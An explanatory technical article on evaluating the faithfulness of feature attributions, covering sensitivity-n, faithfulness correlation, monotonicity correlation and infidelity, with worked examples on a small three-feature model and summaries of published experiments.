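# Infidelity, Sensitivity-n and Other Random-Perturbation Tests of Feature Attributions

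## Attributions as predictions of output change

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents its contribution to that output. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the entries on a loan application. The output is a single score, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to one class. A feature's number is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

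People act on attribution scores. A lender in the United States that turns down an application must state its principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed giving the factors with the largest attribution scores as those reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) works through that case. If the attribution misdescribes the model, the applicant gets a false reason. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model does, whether or not people find it convincing.

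Faithfulness is hard to judge by eye, and the available methods disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of features. For a deep network, the correct attributions are usually unknown, but attributions can still be tested as predictions of how the output will change. If a feature has a score of 3, removing it should lower the output by about 3, which anyone who can run the model can check. Sensitivity-n, infidelity and faithfulness correlation are all based on this idea, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) groups them together in its metric catalogue.

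### Baselines and the main methods

Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so "removing" a feature means overwriting it with a substitute value, called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example, or a blurred copy of the image. None of these is neutral. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a baseline value is also a legitimate input value, so the model cannot distinguish a missing feature from one that happens to be zero. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the background is −1 and the pen stroke is 1, so a pixel "removed" by setting it to zero becomes a grey halfway between the two.

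Six methods come up often. The simplest is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the given input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used its absolute size to find the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016, *Not Just A Black Box*). Because slopes can change on the way to zero, integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages each feature's slope along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies it by the feature's change between those two points.

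The other three methods don't use gradients. Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop in output. It derives from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covered portions of an image to see which parts of the scene mattered. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the change in output when that feature is switched from its baseline to its actual value, averaged over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many perturbed copies of the input and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and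 Lee, 2017) proved that, with one particular choice of weights, such a fit returns the Shapley values exactly.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy completeness, meaning that their attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Gradient and occlusion attributions generally don't. Completeness tests only one prediction, the output change when all features are replaced by their baseline values at once, so different attributions can satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while Shapley values give each feature one half. Both attributions are complete, and they concede that preferring one over the other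 "seems somewhat subjective".

### Slopes and contributions

The gradient answers a different question from the other methods, and confusing the two kinds of answer spoils any comparison. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with an investor. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go to the second investment, where it would add nearly ten times as much capital. If the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, with $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints $1,000 for this last figure, but its total of $115,000 requires $10,000.) Most of the capital therefore comes from the first investment, even though the second has the larger slope.

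| | First investment | Second investment | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.05 | 10 | Second |
| Contribution, baseline 0 | 105,000 | 10,000 | First |

Both rows are correct, but they rank the features in opposite order, even for such a simple model. A local attribution gives the slope of the output with respect to each feature, while a baseline-oriented attribution divides the change in output from baseline to input among the features.

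The two kinds of attribution have no settled names in the literature. Ancona and colleagues call them "local" and "global", and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) follows them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the terms, calling the coefficients of a linear model its "global" attribution and the coefficients times the input its "local" one. Many authors also use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction, which covers both kinds, whereas "baseline-oriented" has only one meaning.

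Slopes and contributions can be distinguished by their units. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, observe that a slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. Their example is sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0), where the slopes are 1 and 0 but the two terms contribute 0 and 1. The contributions are 0 and 1 only because they count each term in full. With a baseline of (0, 0), the input would equal the baseline, and every complete attribution would sum to zero.

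An attribution's units determine how to calculate the output change it predicts. A contribution is already a predicted drop in output, but a slope must first be multiplied by the size of the perturbation. Selling the second holding reduces final capital by 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 dollars, and comparing that loss with the slope of 10 alone would wrongly suggest that the attribution had failed. For this reason, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) advises comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

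### Order versus size

An older family of tests makes much less use of the attribution scores. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) perturbs the regions of an image one after another, most relevant first, and tracks the fall in the class score. A second run starts with the least relevant regions, and the score should then fall more slowly. The wider the gap between the two curves, the better the attribution.

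A ranked-deletion test uses the attribution only to decide which features to remove first, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 earn the same result as scores of 100, 2 and 1. A forecasting test chooses its perturbations without using the scores, then compares the scores' size and sign with the observed change in output. Shanklin and colleagues make the same distinction between criteria where attribution values "should predict or track observed score changes" and criteria where perturbing the top features should change the output. In their view, nothing in a list of scores determines whether it should be read as a forecast, a ranking or a selection of the highest-scoring features.

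The choice matters, as they show with a made-up model of four features whose output is 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) predicts those drops exactly, while (2, 1, 4, 3) has a mean squared error of 28. Deleting the two top-ranked features under the first attribution, features 1 and 2, lowers the output by 14. Deleting the top two under the second, features 3 and 4, lowers it by 19, so a deletion test favours the attribution that predicted the single removals worse. The cause is an interaction, meaning that the joint effect of several features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The first attribution is exact only for single removals, and it implies a drop of just 3 when features 3 and 4 are removed together.

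Ancona and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real network. They deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order ranked by occlusion, and again in the order ranked by integrated gradients. At first the occlusion ranking changed the output faster, but after about 20 deletions the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They took this to mean that occlusion describes each pixel in isolation while integrated gradients describes pixels acting together, and they devised sensitivity-n to test that idea systematically.

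Both families of test may run the model on off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop simply because such an input is strange, in which case the drop doesn't measure the importance of the removed features.

### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" names three unrelated things in this literature, quite apart from Mamalakis and colleagues, who use it for the gradient itself.

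Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the axiom that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, and so is gradient times input. Any complete method satisfies the axiom, since it must attribute the whole output difference to the one feature that differs. A second axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires zero attribution for any feature on which the function does not depend.

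Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, is the property that the attributions of any n features sum to the change in output caused by removing those features. When n is the total number of features, it reduces to completeness.

Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, measures how much the explanation, rather than the model's output, changes when the input changes slightly. It is the largest distance between the original attribution and the attribution recomputed at any point within a small radius of the input. Low values are good because they mean that near-identical inputs get near-identical explanations. But an explanation that never changes, whatever the input, scores a perfect zero, so a stable explanation can still be entirely unfaithful.

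### A model with three features

A model small enough to check by hand shows what a forecasting test has to work with:

f(x) = x₁·x₂ + 2·x₃

The output is 3 at the input (1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0). Features 1 and 2 interact, because their product is 0 when either feature is 0. Feature 3 contributes to the output independently of the other two.

Four methods give two different attributions for the output. Attribution A, (1, 1, 2), comes from occlusion and from gradient times input. Removing each feature alone lowers the output by 1, 1 and 2, and the slopes at (1, 1, 1) are also 1, 1 and 2. Attribution B, (0.5, 0.5, 2), comes from integrated gradients and from Shapley values. On the line from baseline to input, the slope for feature 1 grows steadily from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5. In the Shapley calculation, feature 1 contributes 0 if it is added before feature 2 and 1 if it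 is added after, which also averages 0.5.

There are seven ways to remove one or more features. Each predicted output change in the last two columns is the sum of the removed features' scores.

| Removed features | Output change | Forecast from A | Forecast from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
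| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A's predictions are exact in five rows and too high by 1 in the two where features 1 and 2 are both removed. A counts their joint effect twice, so its scores sum to 4 instead of 3 and it is not complete. B is complete, and its predictions are exact in three rows and too low by 0.5 in the four where only one of features 1 and 2 is removed. Ranked deletion gives the same result for both attributions because each ranks feature 3 first and ties the other two. In either case, the output falls from 3 to 1 and then to 0.

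## Sensitivity-n and the correlation tests

Sensitivity-n grew out of a disagreement between two heat maps. Ancona and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits, then used two methods to explain why it classified one image as a zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the blank space in the middle of the digit. Occlusion did not, and its map looked more scattered. Most people would prefer the first map, since an empty middle is a sensible reason to call something a zero. Ancona and colleagues distrust that preference because people favour explanations that match their own expectations, which penalises methods that accurately reflect what the network does.

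In the deletion test on the same image, integrated gradients overtook occlusion after about 20 pixels, which suggested to the researchers that the two methods measure different things. One blank pixel in the middle may matter little while its neighbours are intact, so occlusion gives it a low score. Removing many of these pixels together can still lower the output a great deal. The researchers therefore varied the number of features removed, since any fixed number would favour one of the two methods.

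### The exact property

The definition needs two quantities. For a set S of features, Φ(S) is the sum of their attribution scores φᵢ, and Δ(S) is the drop in output when all of them go to the baseline together:

Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x with the features in S at baseline)

An attribution satisfies sensitivity-n if Φ(S) = Δ(S) for every set S of exactly n features.

Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. When n equals the total number of features, the only set to check is the whole input, so sensitivity-n is the same as completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies.

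Sensitivity-n is much harder to satisfy for values of n in between. A digit image has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs, and sensitivity-2 requires 784 scores to predict the effect of every pair exactly. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they studied can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

Even the three-feature model f(x) = x₁·x₂ + 2·x₃ shows the difficulty at the input (1, 1, 1). Attribution A, (1, 1, 2), satisfies only sensitivity-1, and attribution B, (0.5, 0.5, 2), satisfies only sensitivity-3. Neither satisfies sensitivity-2, because A fails on the pair {1, 2} and B fails on {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

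### From property to metric

Since exact success is impossible on most networks, Ancona and colleagues measured how strongly Φ(S) and Δ(S) are correlated. For each input and value of n, they drew 100 random sets of n features, computed both quantities for each set and took the Pearson correlation. This is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one and 0 when there is no linear relation. They repeated this for values of n from one to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs. The result for each method is a curve of average correlation against n.

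They gave every feature the same chance of selection because they assumed nothing about which features belong together, so the test can be used on text as well as images. For colour images, they added up each pixel's scores over its three colour channels and set all three channels to zero together. For text, they did the same with the numbers in each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word inside the network. They always used zero as the baseline. They defend this choice by noting that networks often give an output near zero for an all-zero input, but concede that it is arbitrary.

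### What the 2017 experiments found

The comparison covered gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. The last two work backwards from the output through the network's layers. LRP divides each unit's share of the output among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the network's activity on the input and on a baseline.

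| Data | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | A fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four activation functions | 97.9–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A small convolutional network | 80.5% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | Inception V3, already trained | 95.9% on the 1,000 images used |
| IMDB (film reviews) | A shallow fully connected network and an LSTM, a recurrent network | 87.3% each |

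Occlusion's correlation fell as n grew in every experiment, though on simple networks it stayed fairly high up to medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for effects that depend on many features at once. This matches their earlier result on the handwritten zero.

The curves also showed that LRP failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus units. LRP can be written as gradient times input, except that at each unit the ratio of the unit's output to its input replaces the slope. Ancona and colleagues suspect that this ratio caused the failure. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 for an input of 0, so the ratio becomes very large when the input is close to 0, and softplus units have the same problem. With ReLU units the ratio equals the slope, so LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input.

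DeepLIFT came very close to integrated gradients with less computation, except on the LSTM, where DeepLIFT loses completeness because the network multiplies internal signals together. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

On the shallow film-review network, all the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. The network came close to adding up a separate contribution from each word, regardless of context. The near-perfect scores therefore mostly reflect how simple the network is and give no reason to prefer one method over another.

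These rankings are now only of historical interest. Ancona and colleagues were not trying to build strong models, even by 2017 standards, and apart from Inception V3 they used very small ones. Their procedure is still used, mostly in simplified forms.

### Three relatives

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed networks that produce relevance scores as part of making a prediction. To check such scores they wanted a "true" influence to compare them with, and since that is rarely available, they used removal as a proxy. They removed features, recorded each drop in the probability of the predicted class and correlated the drops with the scores:

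faithfulness estimate = corr over i of (φᵢ, Δ({i}))

This is close to sensitivity-n at n = 1, so occlusion scores a perfect 1 if it uses the same baseline and the same output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could remove a feature cleanly in their own networks by setting its coefficient to zero. They note that this isn't possible in an ordinary image classifier, so the tester has to paint pixels black or fill them with an average.

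Faithfulness correlation comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It keeps the two quantities of sensitivity-n but uses one set size where Ancona and colleagues used a range:

faithfulness correlation = corr over random S of size n of (Φ(S), Δ(S))

The result is a single number for each input, which fits in a benchmark table more easily than a curve does. It also hides the pattern that Ancona and colleagues were looking for, since the score of a method that does well on small subsets and badly on large ones depends on the size chosen. Bhatt and colleagues also leave the choice of baseline open, mentioning the mean of the training data and a baseline learned by a generative model. They warn that a sample of subsets may not estimate the correlation accurately.

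Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, start from a different idea of importance: a feature matters to the extent that the prediction would be imprecise if its value were unknown. They hold the other features fixed, draw new values for feature i from a probability distribution and average the resulting loss, a measure of how far the new predictions are from the original one:

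eᵢ = average loss when feature i takes random values

monotonicity correlation = Spearman correlation over i of (absolute value of φᵢ, eᵢ)

Spearman correlation compares only the rank order of two lists. The loss treats a rise and a fall in the output the same way, so the test uses the absolute value of the attribution. The new values may be drawn independently of the other features or conditionally on them. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez link this choice to whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

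| Test | Perturbation | Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | Random sets of n features to baseline, for many n | Φ(S) and Δ(S) | Pearson, one value per n |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size to baseline | Φ(S) and Δ(S) | Pearson |
| Faithfulness estimate | Single features removed | φᵢ and the drop in class probability | Linear |
| Monotonicity correlation | Single features given random values | Absolute value of φᵢ and average loss | Spearman |

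### Recent use

Researchers still use all three related tests, often together. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) uses them to compare eight versions of three methods on small datasets of 8×8 digit images, wine measurements, and recordings from patients with Parkinson's disease. The paper's own method scores a feature by how much fixing that feature's value reduces the variance of the output near the input. For faithfulness correlation, the paper draws 100 sets of 6 features, and for the other two tests it perturbs one feature at a time. The digit images have 64 features, so 100 draws are a tiny sample of the about 75 million possible sets. The wine model takes 11 features, so there are only 462 possible sets.

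They ran each test with two kinds of replacement value, random and black, and the order of the methods nearly reversed. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a weighted linear fit, had the best average rank on faithfulness correlation with random values, 2.13, and the worst with black, 6.63. One version of LIME moved from 6.50 to 3.13, the best. (The text also credits VARSHAP with leading on monotonicity correlation, but with random values the table puts KernelSHAP ahead, 2.00 to 2.50.)

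Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, worked at a much larger scale, with two image classifiers and three sets of photographs. Each input has 150,528 features, one for each colour value of each pixel. For faithfulness correlation, they replaced 100 random sets of 7,526 features, about 5% of the total, with the average colour of the training images. For the other two tests, they sorted the features by attribution and divided them into 48 groups of 3,136. Because the attributions determine which features change together, these versions are closer to ranked deletion than the original definitions are.

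The highest faithfulness correlation was 0.21, from integrated gradients averaged over 16 baselines of random noise, and every other method scored below 0.08. The same method scored 0.55 on the faithfulness estimate. Part of the gap is probably because random sets of 7,526 features resemble one another, each containing a mixture of strong and weak features, whereas the sorted groups differ sharply. With only 100 sets, chance can produce correlations of around ±0.1 on a single image, so correlations this small are meaningful only as averages over many images.

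Kavak and Wachinger still found the test useful. Guided backpropagation put its highest-scoring pixel on the object in 84% of images, but it produced almost the same map for every class, and its faithfulness correlation was zero to three decimal places. They infer that such maps outline objects without showing what affects the prediction.

Their comparison between other methods is harder to interpret. Integrated gradients with a black baseline averaged 0.02 and gradient times input averaged 0.07. The test fills in the average ImageNet colour, which lies between −0.19 and −0.03 on their colour scale, where black is −1 and mid-grey is 0. Gradient times input has an implicit baseline of 0, close to that average, so its advantage may come partly from the match.

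### What correlation cannot detect

Correlation does not distinguish attributions A and B on the three-feature model, although the exact property did. Removing each feature alone gives true drops of 1, 1 and 2. A predicts 1, 1 and 2, and B predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 2. Both sets of points lie on a rising straight line, so both correlations are exactly 1. Both are also 1 at n = 2, where the true drops are 1, 3 and 3, A predicts 2, 3 and 3, and B predicts 1, 2.5 and 2.5. A's correlation is 1 even though its prediction for removing features 1 and 2 together is twice the true drop.

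Far worse attributions also pass. Multiplying every score by a positive number λ and then adding a constant c changes the sum for any set S of n features from Φ(S) to λΦ(S) + nc. Since n is the same for every set in the test, nc is a constant, and neither adding a constant nor multiplying by a positive number changes a correlation. The attribution (0, 0, 1) therefore scores 1 at both sizes, although it assigns no effect to features 1 and 2. So does (−5, −5, −4), which assigns a negative effect to every feature, although all three raise the output.

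The constant escapes only because each test uses sets of one size. Pooling all seven possible removals in a single correlation makes nc vary with n and brings the last attribution down:

| Attribution | n = 1 | n = 2 | All seven removals pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B: (0.5, 0.5, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| (−5, −5, −4) | 1 | 1 | −0.56 |

Even the pooled test ranks A below (0, 0, 1). Ancona and colleagues plot a curve over many values of n, but they compute each point at a single n, so the curve doesn't detect the constant either.

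This weakens one of their conclusions. They argue that the methods can correctly report evidence against a class, because the methods produce signed scores and the correlation comes close to 1 for at least some n. But a high correlation at fixed n doesn't establish that the signs are right, as (−5, −5, −4) shows. Their deletion curve supports the conclusion better, because the output rose when they removed pixels with negative scores.

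Monotonicity correlation misses a different kind of error because it takes absolute values. It scores (−1, −1, −2) the same as A, whereas the other tests give that attribution a score of −1. It does reject (−5, −5, −4), whose absolute values rank feature 3 last when it should be first.

Correlation is also undefined when either quantity is constant. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), removing any one feature lowers the output by 1. The attribution (1, 1, 1) is correct, but the formula divides zero by zero. This also happens for any model when n equals the total number of features, because only one set has that size and it gives only one data point. The metric therefore cannot test completeness, which is sensitivity-n for that value of n. A benchmark has to drop inputs with undefined correlations or adopt a convention for them. Kavak and Wachinger report correlations for one method,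 Guided Grad-CAM, on only 960 of 1,000 ImageNet images, perhaps because some of its maps are zero everywhere.

### Why its defenders accept this

People who use these tests largely intend them to ignore scale. Bhatt and colleagues ask that the change in output be "proportional to the sum of attribution scores", which leaves the multiplier free. This allows comparison of methods whose scores are in different units, such as VARSHAP, whose scores are in units of variance. Suppose a linear model has weights 1, 2 and 3, every input is 1, and every feature has the same variance. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 1, 2 and 3, while VARSHAP's scores are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9. The scores are badly wrong as literal predictions of the drops, but their Pearson correlation with the drops is 0.99 and their Spearman correlation is 1. Such high correlations seem fair, since VARSHAP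 was not designed to predict drops.

In some uses, only the order of the attributions matters. The Wells Fargo procedure for explaining loan refusals names the factors with the largest Shapley contributions, so doubling every contribution would not change the notice the applicant receives. United States rules do not require the lender to say how or why each factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that the Wells Fargo procedure ranks possible notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would. The variant switches random groups of factors to the values of an approved applicant and correlates the improvement in the credit score with the share of the notice's factors that are in the group. If nothing varies, Shanklin and colleagues give every notice the same score.

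Allowing an added constant is harder to defend. If output changes are proportional to attribution sums, then a set of features whose scores sum to zero should have no effect, and a constant breaks that rule. Pearson correlation ignores the constant, so the metric is looser than the requirement Bhatt and colleagues set out. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez partly address this with a separate count of features that score zero but affect the output, or score above or below zero but don't affect it. That count would catch (0, 0, 1), which no correlation at a fixed subset size can do. Reading a score of 3 as a drop of 3 requires a test that compares the numbers themselves, as infidelity does.

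## Infidelity: squared error under chosen perturbations

An attribution's infidelity is the average squared difference between the output changes it predicts for chosen input perturbations and the actual changes. Yeh and colleagues proposed the metric in 2019 as a more general form of sensitivity-n. Unlike correlation, infidelity penalises scores of the wrong size.

The correlation that Ancona and colleagues used covered only perturbations that set features to a fixed baseline. Yeh and colleagues wanted to allow random changes of any kind. They also objected that the correlation was hard to optimise. With squared error, a short formula gives the best attribution for any choice of perturbations, so researchers can use the metric to design explanations as well as to judge them.

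### Definition and perturbations

The tester first chooses a perturbation distribution μ. A draw I from μ contains one number per feature, the amount to subtract from that feature, and the model then runs on x − I. The attribution φ predicts a drop of I·φ, which is short for I₁φ₁ + I₂φ₂ + … over all the features:

infidelity(φ) = average over I of (I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

A perfect attribution has an infidelity of 0. Infidelity has no upper limit and is measured in squared units of the model's output, so its values aren't comparable across models or datasets.

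This formula is for slopes. For contributions, when the perturbation sets a random set S of features to the baseline, the predicted drop is Φ(S), and the formula becomes:

infidelity(φ) = average over S of (Φ(S) − Δ(S))²

Sensitivity-n correlates these same two quantities. Captum's *Metrics*, the documentation for a software library of explanation methods, recommends real-valued perturbations for slopes and on-or-off perturbations for contributions.

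Yeh and colleagues suggest five kinds of perturbation:

| Perturbation | Input on which the model runs |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The baseline itself |
| Feature subset | The original input with some features at baseline |
| Noisy baseline | The baseline plus random noise |
| Several baselines | One of several baselines, drawn at random |
| Square patches | The original image with a random square removed |

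The noisy baseline addresses a limitation of completeness, which depends on one exact baseline and doesn't allow for noise in it. The square patches are for images, where Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels destroys very little information because the surrounding pixels show what was there.

Shanklin and colleagues break metrics of this kind down into three choices: which perturbed inputs to compare with the original, how to assess each comparison, and how to combine the assessments. Infidelity assesses each comparison by squared error, combines the results by taking the mean, and leaves the choice of perturbed inputs to the tester. They also show that infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two common tests for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in class probability after deleting the words an explanation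 selects, and sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the others.

### The attribution with the least infidelity

Finding the attribution with the least infidelity is a linear regression. The perturbations are the explanatory variables, the output changes are the data to fit, and the scores are the coefficients. The regression has no intercept, because an attribution always predicts no change when nothing is perturbed. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the solution:

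φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))]

Here E is the average over μ, and I Iᵀ is the table of products IᵢIⱼ for every pair of features. The solution is unique if the averaged table has an inverse. The table has no inverse for handwritten digits on a black background with a black baseline, because removing a black pixel leaves the image unchanged. In that case Yeh and colleagues solve for contributions directly, using a list of ones and zeros that marks the removed pixels.

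"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" describes the attribution that minimizes infidelity as a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients appear because subtracting a perturbation I from the input x changes the output by the dot product of I and the integrated gradients between x − I and x. The paper notes that any vector with the same dot product could replace the integrated gradients, so the calculation needs only the model's outputs.

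The three-feature model f(x) = x₁·x₂ + 2·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) makes a convenient example, because slopes and contributions predict the same drops when every feature goes from 1 to 0. If all seven removals are equally likely, adding up the products over the removals gives three equations:

4φ₁ + 2φ₂ + 2φ₃ = 8

2φ₁ + 4φ₂ + 2φ₃ = 8

2φ₁ + 2φ₂ + 4φ₃ = 11

The solution is (0.625, 0.625, 2.125). The table compares its errors with those of attribution A, (1, 1, 2), and attribution B, (0.5, 0.5, 2).

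| Removed features | Output change | Error of A | Error of B | Error of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| {2} | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| {3} | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Infidelity | | 2/7 (0.286) | 1/7 (0.143) | 0.089 |

The optimum has the lowest infidelity, but it isn't exact for any of the seven removals, and its score for feature 3 is wrong. Removing that feature always lowers the output by 2, whatever else is missing, and both A and B give it a score of 2. The regression gives it 2.125 because it has to spread the error from the interaction between features 1 and 2. With those two at 0.625 each, the drops left for feature 3 in the four removals that include it are 2, 2.375, 2.375 and 1.75, which average 2.125. Low infidelity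 therefore means that the predictions are good on average, but individual scores can still be wrong. No attribution can have an infidelity below 0.089 here, because the interaction rules out an exact fit.

### Perturbations that recover known methods

Yeh and colleagues show that several existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbation. If each draw changes one feature by a tiny amount, the best score for that feature is the slope of the model's output with respect to it, so the optimum is the gradient. If each draw sets one feature to zero, the best contribution is the observed drop in the output, which is what occlusion measures.

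If every draw moves the whole input to the same baseline, any complete attribution has zero infidelity. On the three-feature model, for example, (1, 1, 1) has the same infidelity as B. Adding noise to the baseline makes the optimal attribution unique. With a baseline of zero and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on each feature, the optimal attribution is (0.25, 0.25, 2.25).

Many researchers instead add noise to the input itself. *FRInGe* (2026), which develops a form of integrated gradients, estimates infidelity from 50 draws of Gaussian noise per image with standard deviation 0.02. For such noise, Stein's lemma implies that the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad. The test therefore favours methods that describe the model's slopes near the image.

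Shapley values need more care. Yeh and colleagues obtain them by removing random sets of features, where the probability of a set of s features out of d is proportional to

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

and C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With three features, each set of one or two features gets a weight of 1/3. For the full set, s equals d and the formula divides by zero, so these weights can't be probabilities.

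Leaving out the full set keeps the regression from recovering the Shapley values. On the three-feature model, equal weights on the six smaller sets give (0.7, 0.7, 2.2), which sums to 3.6 although the full change is 3. Lundberg and Lee, who derived the weights, explain that the infinite weight on the full set forces the scores to sum to the full change. With that constraint, the same regression gives the Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5, 2). A very large finite weight comes close, and weighting the full set 100 times as much as each of the others gives (0.503, 0.503, 2.003).

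| Perturbation of the three-feature model | Attribution with the least infidelity |
|---|---|
| Tiny change to one feature | (1, 1, 2), the gradient |
| One feature to zero | (1, 1, 2), occlusion |
| Gaussian noise around the input | (1, 1, 2), SmoothGrad |
| All features to zero | Any attribution that sums to 3 |
| All features to zero plus noise | (0.25, 0.25, 2.25) |
| Seven removals, equally likely | (0.625, 0.625, 2.125) |
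| Removals with Shapley weights, total forced to 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 2), Shapley values |

### Rescaling

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues didn't use infidelity quite as they had defined it. They first multiplied each attribution by whatever single number would give it the lowest infidelity, a step they call "optimal scaling" and mention only in an appendix. Captum gives the formula for the multiplier and notes that it matches their published code:

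β = E[(I·φ) · change] / E[(I·φ)²]

where "change" is f(x) − f(x − I). Substituting βφ for φ in the definition of infidelity gives:

rescaled infidelity = E[change²] · (1 − r²)

r = E[(I·φ) · change] / √(E[(I·φ)²] · E[change²])

The quantity r is an uncentred correlation, a Pearson correlation computed without subtracting the averages. Because E[change²] depends on the model and the perturbations but not on the attribution, rescaled infidelity ranks attributions for any one input by r² alone. Yeh and colleagues set out to replace correlation, but their experiments measured a quantity closely related to the correlation in sensitivity-n.

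Like correlation, rescaled infidelity is suitable for comparing methods whose scores are in different units, but it no longer tests whether a score of 3 means a drop of 3. The table shows the effect of rescaling for the three-feature model, with all seven removals equally likely.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Best multiplier | Rescaled infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum: (0.625, 0.625, 2.125) | 0.089 | 1 | 0.089 |
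| B: (0.5, 0.5, 2) | 0.143 | 1.11 | 0.095 |
| A: (1, 1, 2) | 0.286 | 0.86 | 0.169 |
| (−1, −1, −2) | 22 | −0.86 | 0.169 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2.29 | 2.75 | 0.536 |
| (−5, −5, −4) | 115 | −0.24 | 0.665 |

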